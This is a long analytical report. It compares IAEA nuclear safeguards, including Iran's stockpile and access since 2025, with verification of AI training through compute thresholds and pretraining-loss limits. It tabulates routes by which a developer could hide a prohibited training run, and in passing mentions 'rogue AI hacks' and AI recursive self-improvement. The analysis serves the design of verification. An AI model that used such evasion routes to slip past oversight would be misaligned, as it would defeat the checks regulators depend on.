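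A swipe sample usually prompts an inquiry rather than settling one, because it does not reveal how much material there was and the particles may have come from somewhere else. In 2003, inspectors found highly enriched particles at Iranian sites where Iran had declared no such enrichment. Iran said the particles had come in on imported centrifuge parts. In 2005, after comparing samples from abroad, the IAEA concluded that the evidence on the whole supported this explanation for most of the particles.

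The Additional Protocol enlarges what a state must declare. The list includes:

- uranium mines and ore-processing plants;
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where it uses no nuclear material;
- factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts;
- exports of such equipment;
- every building on a nuclear site, and what it is for;
- general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

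The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can normally visit a declared location at 24 hours' notice, and other buildings on a site they are already inspecting at two hours' notice. They can take samples at these places, and can ask to sample at locations the state has not listed. Sampling a whole region to look for a hidden plant would need separate Board approval.

If Iraq had accepted such rules in the 1980s, inspectors could have asked to see the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha on the day of a visit. A government hiding a plant would leave it off the longer form too. But it would then have to keep more statements consistent, about its ore, factories, imports and buildings, and inspectors could check some of those statements by visiting the sites.

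The protocol still limits inspectors, who are not allowed to check the additional declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and a state can arrange a visit so as to protect commercial secrets. The protocol is also voluntary. By about 2021, 137 states had one in force, but Argentina, Brazil and Syria, which all had nuclear facilities, did not.

The IAEA also checks states' declarations against satellite images, scientific papers, trade records and news reports. Analysts might notice, for instance, that a university has published work on a process its government has not declared. The IAEA also accepts information from third parties, including other governments and their intelligence services. It checks this information and, if necessary, asks the state concerned for an explanation. In 2014, however, it said that the overwhelming majority of its information would continue to come from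 states themselves and from its own safeguards work.

This is the closest the IAEA comes to broad monitoring, and it has changed inspectors' work. New recruits train for three to four months and now learn observation, interviewing and negotiation in addition to measurement. Trainers want people who will ask about a locked room as well as count the drums outside it. The agency has found it hard to recruit analysts of satellite images and social media, so public material may not be analysed properly even when there is plenty of it.

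For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The agency can then reduce some routine inspections at declared sites, so wider information partly replaces measurement. This is reasonable when material stolen from a declared site would pose a risk only if there were a hidden plant to process it, but it would be unwise if analysts became confident merely because they had found nothing.

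### Planning around routes to a weapon

With more kinds of information available, the IAEA had to decide where to look. Since the late 1980s it had followed the Safeguards Criteria, a list that set the number and thoroughness of inspections for each type of facility and material. The IAEA later acknowledged that this encouraged staff to complete the listed activities instead of asking whether they would detect anything. Under the state-level concept, a name it has used since 2004, the IAEA plans safeguards for a country's nuclear activities as a whole.

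Planning starts with an acquisition path analysis. Analysts list the technically plausible ways a state could get material for a bomb, break each into steps, and decide what inspectors would have to detect at each step. As in planning ordinary inspections, they do not judge the government's intentions. They also leave out how the weapon would be designed and made.

The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The state could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and extract the plutonium in a secret reprocessing plant. Two of the four steps happen at declared sites and two at undeclared ones. In a second example, which starts from spent fuel, the agency matches different measures to each step:

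| Step toward a weapon | Measures against it |
|---|---|
| Taking spent fuel assemblies from a declared reactor | Material accountancy and inspections |
| Reprocessing them secretly in a shielded cell at a declared research reactor | Checks of the building against its declared design, and inspections |
| Converting the plutonium to metal at an undeclared site | Open-source information, and complementary access where the state has accepted it |

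A calculation with invented probabilities shows what the method adds. Suppose that inspectors have an independent 20% chance of detecting each step of a four-step path. They would then have a 59% chance of detecting at least one step. If accurate measurement at the declared conversion plant raised the chance at the first step to 90%, the chance of detecting at least one step would rise to 95%. But if the state mined its own uranium and bypassed the plant, only the three steps at 20% would remain, and the chance would fall to 49%.

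One strong measurement can cover a whole path, as long as the path goes through it, so the agency gives higher priority to detection tasks that cover several paths. The Safeguards Criteria set detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90% for inspections of declared material, where sampling theory can support them, but a figure for finding an undeclared workshop would be mostly guesswork.

Some states resisted the concept. In September 2012 the IAEA's General Conference, which includes all member states, asked for a report on it. When the Board discussed that report a year later, a number of states wanted further explanation. Russia was the most outspoken critic. The critics feared that the agency was giving itself new powers, would treat some states more harshly than others for political reasons, and would rely on intelligence from governments with a stake in the outcome. Six technical meetings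 followed in the first seven months of 2014.

In reply, the IAEA said that the concept created no new rights or obligations for states or for the agency, and did not change how it interpreted existing ones. A state without an Additional Protocol would not have to supply what the protocol requires. The agency would consult each state on its plan and use a closed list of six factors, including the state's nuclear facilities, the quality of its own accounting system and its cooperation with inspectors. All states with the same type of agreement would go through the same process.

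The agency seems to be right on the legal point, since every measure in a plan has to come from an agreement the state has signed. The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to dismiss, because tailored plans are meant to allow different numbers of inspections in states with identical agreements. The agency describes its six factors as objective, but assessing how well a government cooperates surely involves some judgement. A fixed checklist avoids this problem, but inspectors then put effort into checks that detect little, and a would-be violator knows what they will do.

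After the reform, the IAEA kept accountancy "at the core" of safeguards and as the main basis for concluding that nobody has diverted declared material. Detecting undeclared material is a separate objective, for which the agency draws on all its other safeguards measures.

### Iran since June 2025

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, which it had applied provisionally since 2016. After that, the IAEA received no updated declarations under the protocol and could make no complementary access visits. It also lost access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. Inspectors continued to measure uranium at the declared enrichment plants, so the agency could still report the declared stock, but it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared uranium.

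On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had cooperated poorly for years over undeclared material and activities at several locations. That day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities that day and the agency stopped its work. The United States bombed three facilities on 22 June. By the end of the month, the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran for their safety.

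The agency's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, put Iran's enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg. Of this, 9,040.5 kg was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use. The masses in the table come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026). The last column gives each mass multiplied by its maximum enrichment.

| Enrichment | Uranium, as hexafluoride | Uranium-235 contained, at most |
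|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |

The uranium enriched to 60% made up less than 5% of the stockpile's mass but about 40% of its uranium-235. It amounted to between ten and eleven significant quantities, at 25 kg of uranium-235 each. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* says that, by the same yardstick, the material was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

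Until the attacks, accountancy was working well on this stock. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. The unverified 8 kg contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. After inspectors left, the agency could not tell whether these figures were still accurate, because it had no new reports, physical inventory or seals that inspectors could check.

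In July 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran that verification of its highly enriched uranium was already overdue under the agency's one-month goal. The IAEA's November report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), states that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the declared material at the bombed sites.

For a while access seemed to be returning. Iran and the agency signed an agreement on procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025, and by mid-November inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power plant and to four undamaged facilities in Tehran. Then, on 20 November, the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. In January 2026 the agency wrote to Iran that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no nuclear material had been diverted. The United States and Israel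 attacked again on 28 February, and verification stopped once more.

By June 2026, the agency had recently been able to inspect only the facilities at Bushehr, out of the 22 Iran had declared. The reactor running there uses Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, far below weapons grade. Inspecting one or two easy sites can therefore keep the inspection count above zero without improving the agency's conclusion about the material that matters most.

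The IAEA still received information from its other sources, but that information had limits. In February 2026, commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. In March, images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz. The agency cited the traffic when it requested an inspection, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying or whether any cylinders had left. Accurate accounts had missed a secret programme in Iraq because the agency lacked wider information, whereas in Iran it had such information but could not use it to work out the amount of material. The agency bases its conclusion on accounting and uses the other sources to check whether the accounts are complete and up to date.

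The new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows that inspectors learn little from a declaration unless they can visit the site. According to the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November 2026, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. By then, the last reliable figure for the uranium enriched to 60% was seventeen months old. Even the one-year period within which the agency aims to detect diversion of low-enriched uranium had ended in June.

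Iran told the agency that talks could not proceed under American threats to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Safeguards were not designed to address this reason for refusal. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances of confidentiality. It says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board meeting on 19 November. Whichever side is right about motives, a government that expects to be bombed has reason to fear that the locations and quantities it declares will be used to choose targets.

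If inspectors return, they may not be able to simply resume the old accounts. Iran would have to report what is left and where, and inspectors would then have to measure it, perhaps in collapsed tunnels or damaged cylinders. If they found 10% less of the uranium enriched to 60% than was estimated for June 2025, the gap would be about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. Bomb damage or theft might explain the gap, and inspectors could not use the record to tell which, because it ended on 13 June 2025.

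## Deciding what must be detected: a threshold and a deadline

A regime for AI compute would need counterparts to the IAEA's two planning numbers, the significant quantity and the conversion time. The quantity would be an amount of training compute, and the deadline for detection would depend on how quickly a violator could finish the training run. The IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium only sets how sensitive the measurements should be, since a state may not divert even 1 kg. But training AI models is legal, so a compute threshold also has to mark the point at which a ban or extra scrutiny begins, and a developer who stops just short of it has broken no rule.

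In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) chose a ceiling on training compute, which a verifier can calculate, as one of their test cases, partly because they had no better option. They suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous models directly, for instance by requiring international approval of a developer's safety case, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to work out what that would involve.

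### From chips to days

The calculation has four terms:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could complete the run with about 29,000 chips in 100 days, or with any other number of chips and days that multiply to the same total.

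The number of chips therefore determines the time left for detection. The last column of the table applies if inspectors visit every 90 days, roughly the IAEA's interval for plutonium in spent fuel, and the run starts at a random point between visits.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Chance that a visit falls during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 579 days | 100% (at least six visits) |
| 29,000 | 100 days | 100% |
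| 100,000 | 29 days | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 3% |

A developer who knew the inspection dates could start just after one visit and finish before the next, which would reduce the last two figures to zero.

The bottom row is no longer far-fetched. Three developers could each use more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, although they divided them among many jobs and sites. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The shortest time in which one site could finish a run of fixed size has therefore halved at the same pace. Visits cannot keep up, so a verifier would need records that cover the time between them, as seals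 and cameras do at a nuclear plant. Those records would also have to reach the verifier quickly, because the developer can copy a finished model as soon as the run ends.

The figure of 2.9 million chip-days is also a middling estimate, whereas the IAEA deliberately chose pessimistic conversion times. An H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so using it would halve the figure to about 1.5 million. A planner who also assumed perfect utilisation would arrive at 585,000 chip-days, a fifth of the original estimate. No developer reaches that speed, but a verifier who wanted to rule out a violation would have to choose and justify a number in this range.

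Large fleets cause a further difficulty, familiar from reprocessing plants. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its jobs, lets a verifier check it, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents would supply 434 million chip-days in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use less than 0.7% of that, so the verifier would have to account for over 99% of the fleet's time to rule out a single hidden run. At a site with 29,000 chips, accounting for three-quarters of the time would be enough.

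### Thresholds in law

The European Union and California both use compute thresholds, though neither bans models that exceed them. Two American federal rules used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but neither is in force now.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute | Presumption of "systemic risk": notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties began in August 2025 |
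| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Transparency reports on new models, incident reports and, for large developers, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 FLOP | Controls on the most advanced models | Rescinded in May 2025 |

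Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for using thresholds as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the results should then determine what precautions the developer takes. Some error is acceptable in a filter, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some paperwork. An international ban on training runs above a fixed size would depend much more on choosing the right number.

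SB 53 also relies on what developers declare. According to the California Assembly's analysis, developers must report safety incidents within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. To answer opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, so the law provides for no outside auditor to check a company's compute total. They also warned in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Coverage has already been a problem at the frontier. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, which state senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, calls a mistake.

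New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) attributes their approach to California's example. Two other measures are still proposals. In November 2026, a report for California's governor recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has added a category for the same risk to a bill called the FRONTIER Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

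### The compute needed for a capability keeps falling

A skilled weapon designer may need less plutonium than a novice, but physics sets a lower limit, and the IAEA has been able to keep the same significant quantity for decades. The compute needed to train a model to a given capability has no known limit of this kind, and it falls when researchers find a better network design, cleaner data or a more efficient training method.

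Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Then they modelled each model's capability as

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate k from b, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because each family's members share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For a fixed capability, the compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

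At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The compute required would fall below the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of California's, after about fifteen months.

The uncertainty is very large, mainly because the three families give different values of k. The next table shows how many chips a developer would need to match today's 10^26 run in 100 days, assuming the same speed and utilisation as before.

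| | 4-fold yearly gain (LLaMA 2) | 6-fold (central estimate) | 20-fold (LLaMA 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 29,000 chips | 29,000 chips | 29,000 chips |
| After one year | 7,200 | 4,800 | 1,400 |
| After two years | 1,800 | 800 | 70 |

Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure, which is well above earlier estimates, but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across all three families, the plausible range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain. Even at the central estimate, a cluster that a verifier could now ignore would be able to do the job.

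The model also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, which may not be true. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that saves only roughly 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Davidson is writing about how fast AI could speed up its own development, but the example is also mildly reassuring for verifiers, because a covert project that trains at a small scale might benefit less from new algorithms than the leading companies report. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small when companies compare one year's model with the next, since one run is only a few times larger than the other.

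### What Anthropic disclosed

Outsiders have mostly had to guess how much compute the leading models use. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic later clarified that these totals include reinforcement learning. Kaplan added that public estimates have typically been too high and that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

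A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, so Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, even if the model is among the most capable in the world. Anthropic would still have duties under the law if it had trained at least one other model above that threshold.

Within hours, users of the forum LessWrong were discussing what the figure means for verification. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on compute verification. One such proposal, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances, and it assumes that verifiers would already be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publication would help covert projects catch up. Another commenter was less pessimistic,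 concluding that a pause in AI development could still work but could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not all, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods have since made training three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP. These numbers are speculative, but Nesov is right that a verifier needs to know the compute behind a particular dangerous capability, which Kaplan did not give. Even if the numbers are right, at a sixfold yearly efficiency gain the compute needed would fall by another factor of three in about seven months.

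Kaplan's figure also seems inconsistent with one from the political debate. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP. Both could be true if other companies train on a much larger scale, or if 10^27 refers only to the very largest models. For Claude, though, Kaplan's statement is better evidence because it comes from the company that has the training records.

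The disclosure seems to be a strong argument against a rule fixed at 10^26, but a much weaker one against compute verification in general. A run just below 10^26 still needs 29,000 chips for more than three months, and few organisations could hide that. But the gap between the compute the best developers use and the compute a well-funded covert project could assemble is shrinking, and is already narrower than many proposals assumed.

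### Changing the threshold or what it counts

Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep pace with better algorithms, but they would need to know how fast algorithms were improving. If they cut the threshold fourfold a year while algorithms improved twentyfold, the threshold would be 25 times too high after two years. A lower threshold would also cover many more developers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed even the EU's existing threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time, whereas efficiency gains require lowering it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller companies with costs that large ones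 can easily absorb.

Setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest training run so far, such as a tenth, would keep the number of covered models manageable. That would suit a law meant to monitor the leading developers, but not a ban on a particular dangerous capability, because the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew while the compute needed for the capability fell. An agreement could instead try to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, but verifiers would then have to monitor research as well as chips.

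A broader definition of training would help wherever the compute threshold is set. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining but warn that agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference. SB 53 already counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but not the experiments that come before the final run. A developer can therefore use a lot of compute to find a better method, then apply it in a run below the threshold.

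For this reason, some recent proposals limit total compute use instead of individual runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have each company log all its workloads in GPU-hours (hours of chip time) and publish the share used for research on making models more capable. In its example, this share falls from 66% to 20% under a slowdown, and serving customers then takes 51%. In California, the attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill "to slow down advancements", in the words of CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of compute that the five fastest-moving companies may devote to recursive self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the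 caps every quarter. Frequent adjustment matters because a company that doubles its chips while keeping research at 20% also doubles its research compute.

A limit on the total removes the incentive to split a run into pieces, and it covers the experiments that make later runs more efficient, but someone has to decide which work counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Ignoring those activities is reasonable if the important discoveries need large experiments, as Davidson's example suggests some do, but the limit would miss any major improvement that can be tested on a few chips.

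Limiting total compute is also an imprecise way to rule out any one model. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could reduce the error in their method to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If this means 6% of all the compute a company uses, the error for a fleet of Anthropic's size would be 26 million chip-days a year, enough for nine runs of 10^26 FLOP. That accuracy might be good enough to verify a general slowdown, but not a ban on single runs.

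### Routes to a prohibited model

The IAEA's acquisition path analysis can be adapted to a ban on models above a compute threshold. The table uses an assumed limit of 10^26 FLOP per training run.

| Route | What the developer does | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| One large run | Exceeds the limit and conceals the run or reports it as other work | A chip inventory and checks on workloads |
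| Several smaller runs | Trains to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, saves the model, and later resumes training as a separate project | A cumulative count for each model and its predecessors |
| Heavy reinforcement learning | Takes a permitted model and adds a long stage of reinforcement learning | Counting that stage, and telling it apart from service to customers |
| Distillation | Trains a new model on the output of a stronger one | Records of where training data came from, and limits on access to the stronger model |
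| Training spread over sites | Links several modest data centres so that none looks large enough | An inventory that includes smaller sites, and checks on the links between them |

The EU and California have tried to close the second route by counting compute cumulatively. But a regulator can add up the stages only if it knows that one model descends from another, and a developer could hide that connection by giving the resumed model a new name.

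Distillation is the most serious problem for a compute threshold, because most of the compute behind a distilled model went into training the stronger model it learned from. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the compute of the final run does not reflect all the compute that contributed to the result. A regulator could add the stronger model's compute to the total, but then a small model trained on a little of the stronger model's output might count as a frontier model. A developer who distils a competitor's model also may not know how much compute the competitor used.

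Scher and Thiergart expect violators of an agreement to spread their training over many sites. Without restrictions, developers would train in a few huge data centres because it is easier, but a ban gives them a reason to accept the inconvenience of using many. Six sites with 5,000 chips each could reach 10^26 FLOP in 96 days if the links between them caused no delay. The chips need not come from a leading developer, since those companies use less than half of the world's AI compute.

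A violator can also combine routes, and better algorithms reduce the compute that each one requires. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold in a year, a developer could then match today's 10^26 run with about 4,800 chips running for 100 days. Two sites with 2,400 chips each would be enough, and an inventory designed around today's largest data centres would miss both.

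## Measuring the model instead of the compute

Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, so regulators would have to keep revising any compute threshold. They could instead limit the trained model, however the developer made it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss and published its own record on that measure. Anthropic replied twelve days later with its own figures and several reasons not to rely on loss alone.

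### How loss is calculated

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate the loss, a researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results over the whole text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the negative logarithms would be 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss would be 1.03. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two measures always rank models in the same order.

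The test text has to be new to the model, or a good score might only reflect memorization. OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019 and has tested on internal code that it keeps out of training since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The losses below are OpenAI's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct token.

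| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

This probability is ten points higher for a model that does original mathematics than for GPT-3.5, and the numbers alone don't show where the new ability would appear. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on this scale. OpenAI's expectation for the next level is therefore an extrapolation, and a regulator who set a limit at 0.70 would be guessing what the limit prevented.

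### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques use what the predictor has learned. He proposes that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone.

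The main attraction of a limit on loss is that loss reflects the combined effect of compute, data and algorithms. A company that finds a training method six times as efficient can stay below a compute threshold while building a much stronger model, but the improvement would show up in the loss. An employee of the AI evaluation non-profit METR who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase. Developers can also calculate loss throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run before it crossed the limit.

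Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. OpenAI had kept them private for years, even though one number per model is about the least a developer can disclose.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four admitted problems with the proposal. Companies' loss figures are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to any particular danger, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki did not name anyone to judge whether a company had kept to the limit.

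### The steep fall in 2026

OpenAI had published losses for 13 models on the same body of code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two joined straight lines to the losses plotted against release dates, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI had not released. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

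The choice of trend line matters to anyone setting a limit. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate but 2.7 years at the earlier one.

A fairly mundane explanation for the bend is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong. The early figures seem to fit this. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which at 0.022 a year should have taken more than three and a half years, but GPT-4 came out in 2023. The gentle first line therefore averages an early drop and a long stall, and the steep second line may partly reflect catching up. If so, a projection from the recent rate would show OpenAI reaching a limit too soon.

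There are also doubts about the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of code. Newer models may also predict code better simply because OpenAI trained them on more of it. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls an artefact unlikely but notes that OpenAI's change of tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also be a problem.

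Switching tokenisers can change a model's loss per token without changing its ability. Suppose one tokeniser cuts a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and another cuts it into 200. If two models predict the passage equally well overall, each with a total negative log probability of 225, the first has a loss of 0.90 per token and the second 1.125. Dividing by characters instead gives both models 0.225. A switch of tokeniser in 2024, if left uncorrected, could distort the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not explain a steep fall that began in 2026.

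### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss, the first being that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The figures come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

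| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart but have almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have prevented GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that a model that predicts text very well tends to be at least fairly capable, but a model with a middling loss may be far more capable than its loss suggests.

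Anthropic competes with OpenAI and calculated the scores itself, but Epoch AI's independent index gives nearly the same result, with o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06. Epoch AI also found that leading scores rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 represents about a year and a half of progress, none of which shows in the loss. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around pretraining scale would become a poor fit as companies turned to reasoning at inference time. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before answering, and OpenAI notes that this does not lower perplexity.

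Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much AI progress would continue under a limit on loss. Ivanov calculated each model's loss at the end of pretraining, corrected for differences between tokenisers, and used that loss and the release date to predict the finished model's score on Epoch AI's index. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would continue under a limit (95% interval 35% to 75%).

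This makes a limit on loss look incomplete but still useful, since halving the pace of progress would be a large effect. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' closed models. The result also comes from a period when companies were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would move people and chips to other methods, which would probably speed up progress at a fixed loss. A limit would therefore probably slow overall progress by half at most.

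Kaplan's second drawback is that a company can shift its model's loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. The third is more troubling, because a limit could make matters worse. A company barred from improving pretraining could train a smaller base model and apply much more reinforcement learning to it, which Kaplan says "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can also strengthen behaviour the developer did not want.

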